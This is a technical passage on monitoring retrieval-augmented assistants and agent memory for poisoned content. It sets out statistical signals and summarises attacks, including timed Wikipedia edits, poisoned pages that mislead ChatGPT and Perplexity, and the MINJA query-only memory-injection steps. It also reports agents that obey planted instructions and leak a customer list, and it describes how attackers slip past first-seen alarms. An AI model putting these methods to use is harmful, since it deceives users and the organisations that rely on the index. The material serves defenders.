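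An attacker can also wait for a poisoned page to stop counting as new. If the monitor treats chunks as new for seven days, a page about a payment due next month can go unread for that long. A longer window would include more of these pages, but also more legitimate text. With a four-week window, up to 8% of the invented index would count as new.

### How many new results to expect

The simplest signal is the share of new chunks in one query's results. Suppose, with a window of seven days, that 2% of the chunks in the index are new, and that each of a query's ten results has an independent 2% chance of being new. The probability that exactly *j* of the ten are new is then

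$$P(j)=\binom{10}{j}\,0.02^{\,j}\;0.98^{\,10-j}$$

For the 5,000 daily queries, the formula gives these numbers:

| New chunks among ten results | Probability | Queries a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.7% | 4,085 |
| One | 16.7% | 834 |
| Two | 1.5% | 77 |
| Three or more | 0.09% | 4 |

About 18% of queries return at least one new chunk by chance, so an alarm on every such query would go off more than 900 times a day. An alarm on queries that return three or more new chunks would go off about four times a day, which a reviewer could manage. An attack with five poisoned texts for one question would stand out, since five new chunks would appear together by chance only about once in nine months.

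A MONOLOGUE document would not stand out, because it adds one new result to one list, as happens in 834 other lists that day. The company has to limit the check to questions where a false answer would be expensive in order to find it. If 50 of the daily queries concern payment details, about nine will return a new chunk by chance. Somebody can look at nine lists, and many will contain the same few chunks.

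These figures all assume that new chunks turn up independently, which is a poor assumption because real changes arrive in bursts. A new travel policy brings a new expense form, a revised FAQ and an announcement in the same week, and they all match the same questions. Suppose the index has 1,000 chunks about travel, and 500 of them are among this week's 2,000 new or edited chunks. A travel question then has a 50% chance of a new chunk in each of its ten places, and a 95% chance of three or more. With 200 travel questions a day, the alarm goes off about 190 times for travel alone, although the share of new chunks in the whole index is still exactly 2%.

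People also ask more questions about things that have just changed, so travel questions would probably increase in the same week. An operator who set the alarm in a quiet month would conclude that the alarm was broken.

A sensible remedy is to calculate the expected share separately for each subject and have a reviewer explain each burst once. If the travel team announced its new policy on Monday, the reviewer can check the announced pages against the team's list and turn off alarms for those versions. But an attacker could add a poisoned page the same week, and one extra page about travel expenses is easy to overlook among 500 new chunks. The approval should therefore cover only specific versions of specific pages, not the whole subject.

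### What happens after an edit

The share of new chunks describes a list of results. Other signals follow a single document from the moment somebody changes it.

The first is the delay between an edit and the first time the search returns the new version. An attacker may ask the target question straight away to see whether the attack has worked, as the MONOLOGUE attacker does once for each document. But an author who has just corrected a page may well do the same. A short delay is also common by chance. If the search returns a chunk *r* times a day on average and at random moments, the probability that it does so within *t* days is

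$$1-e^{-rt}$$

The average chunk in the invented assistant appears once every two days, so *r* is 0.5. It has a 2% chance of appearing within an hour of indexing and a 39% chance of appearing within a day. If 2,000 average chunks are indexed each week, about 41 of them would appear in their first hour. The glossary, which appears 1,000 times a day, would first appear about a minute and a half after indexing, on average. The delay between indexing and first appearance is therefore informative only when compared with the same page's earlier retrieval rate, which a brand-new page doesn't have.

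The delay is more useful for planning. If only 39% of average chunks appear within a day, a reviewer who reads new text once a day would often see it before any employee does. For this purpose, the delay should start at the indexing time, since no query can return a version before it is indexed.

A rank jump is a large rise in a document's position after an edit. To measure it, the system keeps the old embedding and scores both versions against the same sentinel queries. In the toy index, the edited parking rules rose only from fourth place to third, but their score rose from 0.60 to 0.94. In an index of 100,000 chunks, the same rise in score could move a page past thousands of others, so the score is worth recording along with the rank. The old and new embeddings of the parking page have a cosine similarity of 0.28, a sign that the page is now about something else.

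Monitoring for rank jumps catches pages that somebody has repurposed, but it misses a changed account number on the genuine Norvik page, because that page ranks first both before and after the edit.

The system can catch that edit by asking a stored question twice, once with the old version of the chunk in the context and once with the new version, while keeping the other nine results the same. For a new page, it compares the answers with and without the page. If the edit or new page changes the account number in the answer, someone in the finance department should confirm the new number.

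This test takes a lot of computation. Five questions for each of 2,000 chunks, with two answers per question, require 20,000 model calls per week, compared with the 35,000 queries that employees send. Models also vary their wording from run to run, so the answers have to be compared on the fact in question rather than the exact text. A changed answer isn't evidence of an attack, since most honest corrections are meant to change the answer. The test is useful for deciding which edits a person should review, and restricting it to payment details, access rights and similar subjects keeps the number of calls manageable.

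The last signal is a large number of new documents about one subject. Pathak and Sharma's design for an admission gate includes a "velocity monitor", which is meant to detect many documents that are each below the gate's limit but lie close together in the embedding space. Suppose the invented index has 500 subjects of equal size, so that each normally gains four new chunks a week. If changes were independent, about four subjects a week would gain ten or more chunks by chance, but a subject would gain 14 or more in a week only about once every six months. Ten poisoned notes about one supplier, on top of the usual four, would therefore be very unusual. In practice, bursts of changes are normal, so there would be many more false alarms than this. An attacker who adds a single document wouldn't trigger this signal.

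### Edits to trusted pages

An attacker's edit to a well-known page can be brief, as long as it is there when the software copies the page into the index.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) studied how an attacker could exploit recent edits to Wikipedia. Companies that train language models usually take Wikipedia's text from snapshots, which at the time of the study began on the 1st and 20th of each month. Each snapshot copied the articles in a fixed order over nearly a day, so an attacker could predict when a given article would be copied, usually to within half an hour. An edit made just before then would stay in the snapshot even if a volunteer reverted it minutes later.

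To estimate how often this would succeed, the researchers combined the errors in their predictions with how long editors took to revert changes between January 2021 and June 2022. About 32% of reversions took more than an hour. The researchers counted an edit as a success only if it was made before the earliest time the copy could have been taken and survived until the latest. By this strict standard, an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of the articles in the English Wikipedia. For other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%, mainly because smaller encyclopedias have more predictable snapshots.

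This figure is a calculation, because the researchers made no edits themselves. It leaves out limits on how fast one user can edit and bans on suspicious addresses, which would stop anyone from changing 6.5% of Wikipedia. It also assumes only one attempt per article, though a patient attacker could try again.

Timing matters for retrieval too, although the 6.5% figure doesn't apply because it depends on Wikipedia's timetable and volunteers. Suppose the invented assistant copies the company wiki every night at 02:00. An attacker edits the travel page at 01:55 and restores it at 02:10. Anyone who opens the page in the morning sees the correct text, but the assistant returns the false version for 180 queries before the next night's copy. The damage ends after a day, whereas a false sentence in a training snapshot stays there for good.

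Randomising the schedule makes this much harder. If the software copies each page at a random time of day, an edit that lasts 15 minutes has about a 1% chance of getting into the index. Carlini and colleagues proposed copying Wikipedia pages in a random order.

How long false text survives depends greatly on who is looking for it. Three newer papers have figures on other kinds of bad text. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) measured how quickly other editors revert newcomers' edits. *Just Dork and Crawl* (2025) tracked Indonesian web pages that intruders had filled with gambling content, and *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) tracked citations of retracted papers.

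| Bad text | Time until somebody fixed it |
| --- | --- |
| Reverted edits, English Wikipedia, 2021–22 | 50% within 5 minutes, 90% within a day |
| Newcomers' edits that other Wikipedia editors reverted within 48 hours | Median 105 minutes |
| Indonesian pages with planted gambling content | Median 32.7 hours, 43% within 24 hours |
| Citations of retracted papers on Wikipedia | Median 1,344 days |

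The first two rows come from studies that counted different edits, so the difference between them doesn't mean that Wikipedia has become slower. The older study covered all users and identified reversions by standard phrases in editors' comments, many of them automatic. The newer one covered only newcomers, some of whose edits were honest mistakes, and left out edits that survived for more than 48 hours. The Indonesian figures are probably too low, since they include only pages that somebody fixed at least once during the month observed, and count offline pages as fixed.

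Citations of withdrawn papers are the best warning for a company, because nothing on the page distinguishes them from other citations. A false account number also looks normal. Obscenities added by vandals are removed in minutes, but a plausible wrong number may remain until a payment goes missing. Most company wikis also have nobody who patrols recent changes.

### New pages on the open web

Agents that search the web can pick up a false page quickly. In early 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his own website that ranked him the best hot dog eater among technology journalists, citing an invented contest in South Dakota. Google's AI answers and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He also invented a ranking of traffic police by Hula-Hoop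 skill, and when his interviewer searched for it during the recording, Google's AI summary repeated the names of his made-up officers.

One journalist ran this demonstration, without repeated trials, on subjects that no legitimate page covered. The result fits the earlier finding that poisoning succeeds most easily where legitimate text is scarce.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later published a rival article that put herself first, but the chatbot she tested still named Germain. Germain thinks this was mainly because a BBC article and several blogs had by then repeated his claim, even though the BBC article said it was false. This suggests that a new page may determine a chatbot's answer when it is the only one on its subject, but not when it competes with several older pages that agree.

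Accurate articles don't necessarily stop models from repeating false claims either. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims circulating online, both before and after it had written about them. Its corrections were also new, and the models may not have searched for them or may have found the false claims more often.

### Holding new text back

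If new text is riskier than old text, a company can delay the assistant's use of it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that, for Wikipedia's snapshots, a five-minute delay would have let editors revert 50% of the bad edits before the snapshot became final, and a one-day delay would have let them revert 90%.

That improvement comes from the volunteers who read recent changes during the day. On a company wiki that nobody patrols, a one-day wait would do little more than delay an attack by a day. Carlini and colleagues add that attackers could choose pages with few active editors, and most pages in a company index probably have few. Waiting is useful only if a person or a check examines the text in the meantime. The admission gate and the test of whether an edit changes an answer could both run during the wait.

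The drawback is stale answers. In the invented assistant, people add or edit about 286 chunks a day. The table shows how many queries would miss at least one chunk that the search would otherwise return, assuming changes are spread evenly across subjects.

| Wait | Chunks held at any time | Queries affected per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One day | 286 | 141 (3%) |
| Three days | 857 | 412 (8%) |
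| One week | 2,000 | 915 (18%) |

Most of those queries would still get a correct answer from the other results. The average is misleading here too, because the queries come in bursts. On the day a new travel policy takes effect, a one-day wait would mean the assistant answered all 200 travel questions using the old rules. Some new text is also urgent. For example, withholding a notice that a supplier's account has been hijacked for a day would help the thief.

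The wait can also delay the removal of poison already in the index. If an employee replaces a false account number with the right one, a rule that holds every edit would keep the false number in use for another day. An approved earlier version should therefore take effect at once, but only if a trusted person restores it. Carlini and colleagues recommend the same restriction for corrections to a held snapshot, because an attacker could otherwise pose as a corrector and delete accurate text.

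A single waiting time for the whole index is hard to justify. The canteen menu can go in immediately, since a false menu does little harm and a stale one is useless. New payment details should wait until somebody confirms them by calling the supplier on a number the company already had. If 1% of new chunks concern payments, about three a day would need this check. In the meantime, the assistant can answer from the previous version and mention that a change is awaiting confirmation, which also warns the employee not to send money yet. For subjects in between, the company can admit new text immediately but read it the same day, starting with chunks that the search has already returned and those from sources it has never returned before.

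## Sources that do not usually appear

An indexing time records when a text became searchable. The rest of its provenance, the record of where it came from and who changed it, can show that a result came from somewhere unusual. That can mean several things, and a monitor needs different information to notice each of them:

| Unusual source | Invented example | What the monitor needs to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
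| A site or system that has never supplied a result | A shared drive that somebody connected last night | Which sources have appeared before |
| A familiar source on an unfamiliar subject | A support ticket answers a question about Norvik's bank account | Which subjects each source usually covers |
| Files of another department or tenant | A salary list turns up in a search by the sales team | Who may read each file |
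| The agent's own memory | A note that the agent saved last month gives the account number | Where the agent got the number |

A tenant is a customer whose data sits in the same system as other customers' data. Detecting another tenant's files in search results takes no statistics, because even one means that the access rules have failed. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend enforcing those rules before the search. If the software removes forbidden files only afterwards, they have already taken places in the top-k from files the user may read. A result from another department in the same company is less clearly a failure, because colleagues share files on purpose.

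### Measuring a change in sources

Suppose the invented assistant normally gets 60% of its results from the company wiki, 25% from support tickets and 15% from the finance wiki. An administrator connects a new shared drive, which supplies 5% of the next day's 50,000 results, or 2,500. The simplest measure is a first-seen rule, which raises an alarm for a result from source *s* if the number of earlier results from that source, $n_s$, is zero:

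$$\text{alarm}(s)=\mathbf{1}[n_s=0]$$

Other measures summarise the whole mix. If $p_s$ is the share of results from source *s*, the sum of squares measures how concentrated the sources are:

$$H=\sum_s p_s^2$$

*H* is the probability that two results picked at random come from the same source. It is 1 if one source supplies everything. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares today's shares *Q* with the usual shares *P* by measuring how far each lies from their average, *M*:

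$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_s P_s\log_2\frac{P_s}{M_s}+\frac12\sum_s Q_s\log_2\frac{Q_s}{M_s},\qquad M=\frac{P+Q}{2}$$

It is 0 bits if the two days have identical shares and 1 bit if they have no source in common. The table compares the day of the new drive with a harmless month-end, when employees ask more questions about payments.

| | Usual day | New shared drive | Month-end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
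| Company wiki | 60% | 57% | 45% |
| Support tickets | 25% | 24% | 25% |
| Finance wiki | 15% | 14% | 30% |
| New shared drive | – | 5% | – |
| Sum of squares | 0.445 | 0.405 | 0.355 |
| Divergence from the usual day | 0 bits | 0.025 bits | 0.026 bits |
| First-seen alarm | No | Yes | No |

The new drive makes the sources slightly less concentrated, so an alarm for high concentration would not go off. The divergence rises, but no more than it does at month-end, when every result comes from a familiar source. The first-seen rule raises an alarm when the drive's first result appears, probably within the first few queries of the day.

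A single poisoned result is far too small to show up in either summary. When a new source takes a small share of the results and the others shrink in proportion, the divergence in bits is about half the new source's share, so one result among 50,000 adds 0.00001 bits. If the company wiki drops from 60% to 58% of results one day and the other two sources gain one percentage point each, the divergence is 0.0003 bits, about 30 times as much.

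The divergence is still worth tracking, because it shows when something has gone wrong with a whole source. If the connection to the finance wiki failed and its results disappeared, the divergence would be about 0.08 bits. It is also more sensitive when the operator calculates it for a single subject. The 50 daily questions about payments return 500 results, and if eight of those results came from a new source, the divergence for payments would be about 0.008 bits.

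An attacker who controls a new source can get past the first-seen rule by publishing harmless pages first. Once a reviewer dismisses the alarm for one of them, the source counts as known. To prevent this, the company can treat a source as new for its first month, or until somebody has read a set number of its results. It can also apply the rule to each pair of source and subject, so that the first support ticket to answer a payment question raises an alarm even if tickets appear in thousands of other results.

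### How many new sources to expect

A first-seen alarm means little if new sources turn up all the time. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, gives the rate to expect:

$$P(\text{the next result comes from a new source})\approx\frac{n_1}{n}$$

Here *n* is the number of results so far and $n_1$ is the number of sources that have appeared exactly once. If many sources in the log have appeared only once, there are probably many other rare sources that haven't appeared yet.

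With three large sources, $n_1$ is zero and any new source is unexpected, but a poisoned page on the company wiki comes from a familiar source. The company could instead count the last person to edit a page as its source. If 14 editors appear exactly once in a week's 350,000 results, the estimate is 14/350,000, or 0.004%, which is two results from new editors a day. A reviewer can easily check two, and one of them might come from a contractor's account that had never edited the wiki before. A page edited through the stolen account of a colleague who edits often would still look normal.

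The estimate assumes that tomorrow's results will resemble past ones. When a company hires 200 people or connects a drive, the number of new editors will exceed the estimate for a harmless reason, so somebody has to tell the reviewers about such changes.

### Keeping the origin attached

These measures need a source for every result, and software can lose that source at several points. When software splits a document into chunks, it has to copy the document's source, author and version to each chunk. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang warn against dropping this information during chunking and embedding, and they list preserving it through to the model's context as an open research problem.

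Summaries are harder because they mix sources and change the wording. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes an agent that reads a web page and saves a note about it in its own words. The page contains an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever somebody mentions backups. Weeks later, a user asks about backups, and the agent finds what looks like its own note and sends the list. Louck calls this laundering and says it can also happen when a trusted tool repeats an attacker's text, or when an attacker plants several untrusted items that seem to confirm each other.

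Louck's remedy is for each new text to inherit the lowest trust level among the texts it draws on. If *y* is a summary of $x_1,\dots,x_m$, its trust is

$$t(y)=\min_i\,t(x_i)$$

The agent can't raise this value by rewriting the text, but the untrusted label spreads quickly. If 5% of the chunks in an index are untrusted and each summary draws on ten chunks at random, about 40% of the summaries (1 − 0.95¹⁰) are untrusted. If the agent then summarises ten of those summaries at a time, more than 99% of the results are untrusted, and the label distinguishes almost nothing.

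A monitor can avoid this by storing a list of each summary's source documents as well as its trust level. A reviewer can then see that nine of the ten inputs were wiki pages and the tenth was an email from outside the company.

### Rejecting untrusted sources

If the company knows where every document came from, it could refuse everything from sources it doesn't trust. Pathak and Sharma compared their admission gate with this rule. The rule stopped every hub they planted, but also every harmless document from an untrusted source. It keeps false alarms to 1% only if at least 99% of benign sources are trusted.

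This follows from the definition, since the rule's false-alarm rate is the fraction of benign documents that the company doesn't trust. In the invented assistant, people add or edit 2,000 chunks a week, so a company that trusts the origin of 90% of them would reject about 200 harmless ones. The perfect detection rate is also true by definition if every planted document counts as untrusted, but an attacker with a wiki login would pass. Pathak and Sharma still need provenance, but only to separate natural hubs from planted ones after the gate has held both back.

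A softer rule ranks untrusted text lower instead of excluding it. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested one in Aegis, an open-source agent memory system that he helped to build. Aegis ranks items by their similarity to the query, plus a bonus for those from trusted channels. For each of 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark on long chat histories, an attacker added three plainly worded false statements to the memory. These made up 1.2% of the memory and cut the share of correct answers from 85% to 30%. A content filter that caught 83% of hidden instructions in another test rejected none of the 360 false statements, which contained no instructions.

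Aegis's default trust bonus made no measurable difference. It could offset a similarity lead of at most 0.175, and the false statements had gained 0.32 in similarity because they were phrased like the questions. Karunanidhi then raised the bonus until it was worth 0.245 in a formula where similarity could contribute at most 0.45, so an untrusted item needed a similarity lead of 0.54 (0.245/0.45) to outrank a trusted one. In a collection where most untrusted items were harmless, this raised accuracy from 32% to 70%. But when the correct answers also came through untrusted channels, the search never returned them, and accuracy was 4%.

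In the toy index, a lead of 0.54 would put the travel policy below the parking rules if the policy came from an untrusted source, even though its relevance score is 0.97 and theirs is 0.60. A bonus that large effectively excludes untrusted sources. Karunanidhi tested only his own system on one benchmark, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate a fault in it.

He suggests limiting how many places untrusted items can fill, though he hasn't built this. With a limit of three places in ten, for example, an attacker couldn't crowd out the trusted pages, and a good answer from an unknown source could still appear. The limit wouldn't keep out a single poisoned document that dismisses the correct answer as outdated.

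### Poison from an expected source

All these rules are weaker if the attacker can choose a source that the system already uses. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *The RAG Paradox* that systems often show their sources so that users will trust the answers, but this also shows attackers where to publish. An attacker can ask a few questions, note which cited sites let anyone post, such as LinkedIn or Reddit, and put the poisoned text there.

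Choi and colleagues tried this on ChatGPT and Perplexity, asking five questions about each target. The targets were either rare species or invented people for whom the researchers had written web pages. Both systems answered every question correctly at first. The researchers then published poisoned versions of the pages on sites such as LinkedIn and Blogger, and asked again.

| Target and system | Poisoned documents retrieved | Correct answers, before and after |
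| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented people, ChatGPT | 99% | 100%, then 5% |
| Invented people, Perplexity | 99% | 100%, then 35% |
| Rare species, ChatGPT | 20% | 100%, then 85% |
| Rare species, Perplexity | 40% | 100%, then 85% |

The results for invented people are close to a worst case because no independent page about them existed. The rare species had genuine pages, and accuracy fell by only 15 percentage points. The prompt told both systems to compare their sources and prefer reliable ones, but this was evidently not enough.

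A monitor that logs only domains would have recorded another result from LinkedIn, which is normal for a system that often cites it. Logging the account that posted the page would add detail, but new accounts are also normal on a site with many millions of accounts. Inside a company, when an assistant cites the finance wiki, every employee can see which pages to edit to influence its answers.

Hiding the sources would be a poor defence. An attacker could still guess that a web assistant uses Wikipedia, and employees would lose their best chance to notice a suspicious author. In Zenity Labs' test of Copilot, the displayed source made it possible to notice the author. It makes more sense to restrict who can edit the pages that the assistant cites for questions where a wrong answer would do serious harm.

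### Search agents on the open web

A company can list everything in its own index, decide who may write to it and delete a bad page, but it has none of these controls over the web, where a search agent regularly encounters new domains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent's log holds 50,000 results and that 4,000 domains appear in it exactly once. By the Good–Turing estimate, the next result has an 8% chance of coming from a new domain. If each of ten results has that chance independently, 57% of queries return at least one new domain, so an alarm for first-seen domains would go off too often to be useful on its own.

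Many familiar domains are also unreliable. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) classed 380 of 8,933 top-ranked search results, or 4.3%, as coming from content farms and similar low-quality sites. At that rate, about 36% of ten-result lists would contain at least one, again assuming independence. The paper also describes a developer who lost about $2,500 after using code from ChatGPT that exposed his private key. The code had come from an untrustworthy page on GitHub, a domain that would be familiar in almost any log.

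SafeSearch measured how an unreliable page affects agents by inserting one, written by a language model, into the genuine results of an agent's first search. The 300 test cases covered false information, hidden instructions, advertising, bias and harmful output, and the agents used 17 different models. The worst combination gave unsafe answers in 90.5% of cases. In it, the software searched for the user's exact words and passed the results to GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025.

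Agents built on reasoning models generally did better, as did those that made better use of several searches. False information that was hard to verify caused the most failures. Reminding the model that search results can be unreliable helped little.

The researchers kept only test cases in which a baseline agent had already failed, because a page that could never mislead any agent would make every agent look safe. The 90.5% is therefore not the share of all bad pages that would mislead such an agent. The experiment is better evidence of how agents differ, and it shows that one bad page among several good ones can mislead an agent.

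An operator whose agent searches the open web therefore has to consider other signals along with the source. A new domain is hardly worth recording in a search about films, but it is worth having a person review one that supplies the only bank account number in the results and changes the agent's answer. For a few subjects, the operator can accept results only from an approved list of sites, though the agent will then miss good pages elsewhere.

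### The agent's memory as a source

Some agents save facts and past solutions and search them during later tasks, much as they search documents. If the log records the source of these items only as "memory", a first-seen rule raises an alarm only when the agent first uses its memory. A poisoned item in memory may have come from another user, a web page or an email.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, showed that an ordinary user can plant such items simply by asking questions. Their attack, MINJA, works on agents whose users share one memory. In their medical example, the attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data:

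1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds a claim that A's data is now stored under B.
2. The agent repeats this claim in its reasoning, looks up patient B, and saves the question and the reasoning as an example for later.
3. The attacker asks again with shorter and shorter versions of the claim. The agent follows its own saved examples, and eventually saves the false reasoning next to a question that looks entirely normal.
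4. When a doctor asks about patient A, the search returns these examples and the agent copies their reasoning.

In tests across three agents and four datasets, the agents produced the false reasoning for 98.2% of the attacker's queries and later for 76.8% of test questions about the victim. The attack needs no access to the memory itself, and it barely affected other questions on three of the four datasets.

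But the agents had few other records in memory. They started with four or none, and gained records from 30 to 50 harmless queries while the attacker sent 10 or 15. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on a medical agent whose memory already held six legitimate records, two of them about the victim. Compared with an empty memory, the success rate fell from 62% to 6.67% for GPT-4o-mini and from 53% to zero for Llama 3.1 8B.

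The retest probably understates the attack's strength. It used one pair of patients and only two attack queries, and the agent found its memories by counting the letters that differ between two questions, whereas the original mostly used embeddings. The success rate with GPT-4o-mini rose to 38% when the agent retrieved ten memories instead of three and the attacker sent four queries.

The original paper also varied the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100, with mixed results. On one medical dataset, the success rate fell from 69% to 31%. On the other, it varied between 82% and 96% without a clear trend, and on a shopping task it stayed between 97% and 99%. Legitimate memories therefore protect an agent only when they resemble the question, just as correct pages protect an index only when they do. For example, a hospital's agent may have millions of records but only two about patient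 A.

The attacker doesn't need to be a user. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent misleading emails to personal-assistant agents, such as one saying that a colleague's address had changed. The agents saved about 98% of the planted content, though current agents tend to keep everything anyway. Later requests activated it about 60% of the time, averaged over five agent designs.

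Scoring memories by how trustworthy they look is unreliable. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues tested a defence in which a model helped to score each new memory. GPT-4o-mini rejected all 23 candidates, which left the memory empty. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 82 of 151 with a perfect score, and 54 of those were poisoned.

Several newer proposals label each memory with its origin. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) records which agent wrote an item, through which interface, how far the system trusted that agent at the time, and every later change. Those fields wouldn't expose the MINJA attack, because the agent itself writes all the malicious records. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) outlines a record that also links each memory to the user request and tool call that produced it. A monitor could then report that the examples retrieved for a doctor's search all came from a single session by another user.

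Louck's system uses such labels to block actions. An untrusted memory can't determine a payment or a recipient unless two independent trusted sources confirm the value or the user approves that exact action. In Louck's benchmark of eight models, laundering attacks succeeded up to 68% of the time against other defences and never against his own. He designed both the benchmark and the defence, and his guarantee depends on the system labelling every channel correctly when it saves a memory. *PerMIT* (2026) also relies on user approval. The agent shows the user the untrusted text and saves a trusted copy if the user accepts it.

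The guarantee also covers only actions the agent takes itself. The agent may still use untrusted memories to answer questions, as long as it shows where they came from. If an employee asks for Norvik's account number, reads a false one and makes the payment by hand, the only protection is the source label beside the answer.

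## What noise in relevance scores does to the signals

A chunk's source label stays the same however an employee words a question, but its relevance score can change, and the chunk is retrieved only if that score puts it in the top-k. Small differences in score often decide which chunks fill the last places. Some of this variation is noise, meaning it has nothing to do with how well a chunk answers the question. Retrieval counts, groups of similar results, and the shares of new chunks and rare sources are all computed from top-k lists, so they partly reflect this noise.

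### What a score of 0.8 means

The search needs relevance scores only to rank chunks. Cosine similarity is not a probability, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of the chunks with that score are relevant.

*What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared six widely used embedding models on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. On a scale from 0 to 1, pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 with one model and 0.189 with another. People rated 24.5% of the test pairs at 0.8 or higher, but the share with a cosine of at least 0.8 ranged from 17.5% to 84.5%, depending on the model.

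All six models put the pairs in a similar order, so they differ mostly in scale. The usual explanation is that embedding models crowd texts into a narrow cone, where even unrelated texts point in roughly the same direction. In a simplified version, every embedding consists of a part that all texts share and a part of its own. If the shared part accounts for a fraction *a* of the squared length, and the texts' own parts have a cosine of *t*, the cosine of the whole embeddings is

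$$s=a+(1-a)\,t$$

With *a* = 0.1, a score of 0.8 means *t* is 0.78, so the texts have a lot in common. With *a* = 0.75, the same score means *t* is only 0.2, because completely unrelated texts already score 0.75.

A fixed similarity limit can therefore fail when a company uses a different model. GuardRAG's upper limit on the distance for grouping results is 0.70, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.755. With *a* = 0.75, almost any two chunks with something in common would be within that distance.

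Even with the same model, a score can also mean different things for different questions. When someone asks the invented assistant for Norvik's account number, the one genuine page that contains it might score 0.74, below several general guides to invoices at 0.80. For a question about annual leave, every chunk at 0.80 might be relevant.

*Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (Abdallah, Holdcroft and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the score of the top result shows that a search has succeeded. The study ran 14 retrievers on 12 sets of difficult questions and counted a search as successful if a correct document was in the top ten. The AUC, here the chance that a successful search has a higher top score than a failed one, was between 0.53 and 0.60, little better than guessing. These results give little support to the view in *Am I on the Right Track?* (2025) that the top score is a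 promising predictor for neural retrievers.

### Calibration and the shape of the scores

Tacheny's remedy is to calibrate each model. He fitted an increasing function that converts a cosine into the human rating to expect, using 5,749 rated pairs. One version is the S-shaped curve

$$g(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha s+\beta)}}$$

where the data determine α and β. Before calibration, a limit of 0.8 selected pairs of very uneven quality. Between 29% and 73% of them, depending on the model, had a human rating of at least 0.8. After calibration, the range was 79–86% across the models and the three kinds of curve tested.

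Tacheny writes that calibration "reduces the bias but not the noise". The calibration function is increasing, so it keeps the results in the same order, although one version can create ties. Calibration therefore helps with similarity thresholds but does not change retrieval counts.

The calibrated values also didn't match human ratings on two other datasets, whose raters had followed different instructions. A company would have to collect ratings for its own questions and chunks, and calibrating on those would still give only an expected rating. To get a probability of relevance, it would need chunks labeled as relevant or not.

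A query's full set of scores contains more information than the top score alone. Veselý, Průšek and Franc (2026), in *Your Retriever Already Knows*, trained a small model to predict whether the top ten results included a page that fully answered the question. The model used 24 features, such as the gap between the first and tenth scores and the length of the question. On 14,514 questions from eight fields, its AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.59 for the top score alone. The AUC fell to 0.71 on a field the model hadn't seen in training. *Uncovering the Limitations of Query Performance Prediction* (2025) also found that such predictors generalise poorly to other collections and search methods.

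In a test on Czech nuclear regulations, questions that the documents couldn't answer had flat score profiles, with no result scoring far above the rest. The 24 features separated them from answerable questions with an AUC of 0.93, while the top score did no better than chance. The features are useful for deciding when an assistant should decline to answer, but they would probably be falsely reassuring about poisoning, which the study didn't test. A page written to resemble a question about an unknown supplier would score far above the other results, and the model could classify that retrieval as successful.

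### A near-tie for the last place

Suppose that for one question the tenth chunk scores 0.742 and the eleventh 0.738. The scores vary with the wording of the question, independently of each other and with a standard deviation of 0.005. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.005, or 0.0071, and the probability that the two chunks swap places is

$$P(\text{swap})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.004}{0.0071}\right)\approx 0.29$$

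where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a lead of 0.02 instead of 0.004, it would be 0.2%. Chunks on the same subject usually gain or lose together when the wording changes, which makes swaps rarer. If the two scores had a correlation of 0.5, the probability would be 21%.

Near-ties have little effect on a large count. A chunk that ranks eleventh by this margin for 100 questions appears in the results for about 29 of them, give or take five. A hub is far above the cut-off for many questions, so a few swaps barely change its total.

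A single list of results is more sensitive to noise. If the search returns three poisoned notes and the third is barely in tenth place, that note drops off the list 29% of the time. That leaves two poisoned notes, and GuardRAG ignores groups of fewer than three.

Noise hardly affects a first-seen alarm for a source. If a chunk from a new shared drive ranks eleventh for 20 questions a day, it has a 99.9% chance of appearing at least once.

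### Where the noise comes from

Six common causes of noise affect the four kinds of signal in different ways:

| Cause | Counts | Groups of similar results | Newness | Sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wording of the query | Hits move between closely ranked chunks | A group gains or loses a member | An old chunk appears for the first time | A rare source appears for one wording only |
| Chunk boundaries | A page's hits spread over several chunks | Overlapping chunks look like copies | Unchanged text counts as new | A source with many small chunks takes more places |
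| Crowded embeddings | Little direct effect | Unrelated chunks count as similar | Little direct effect | Little direct effect |
| Approximate index | Some chunks lose hits | A group loses a member | A new chunk goes unseen | A source's first result comes late |
| Reranker | Counts before and after it differ | The final list has fewer chunks to compare | A new chunk drops out | A source's share changes |
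| New embedding model | Old counts no longer apply | Old distance limits no longer apply | Re-indexed chunks look new | Shares change although no document has |

The wording of a query can have a large effect on the results. *Hybrid Retrieval for COVID-19 Literature* (2026) rewrote queries in three styles and measured nDCG@10, a standard score for how well a search orders its top ten results. For search by embeddings alone, a conversational style lowered the score by 11.6% and a keyword style raised it by 3.0%. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) found that the overlap between the brands commercial assistants recommended was 21–32 percentage points lower after a cosmetic rewording than when the same question was repeated.

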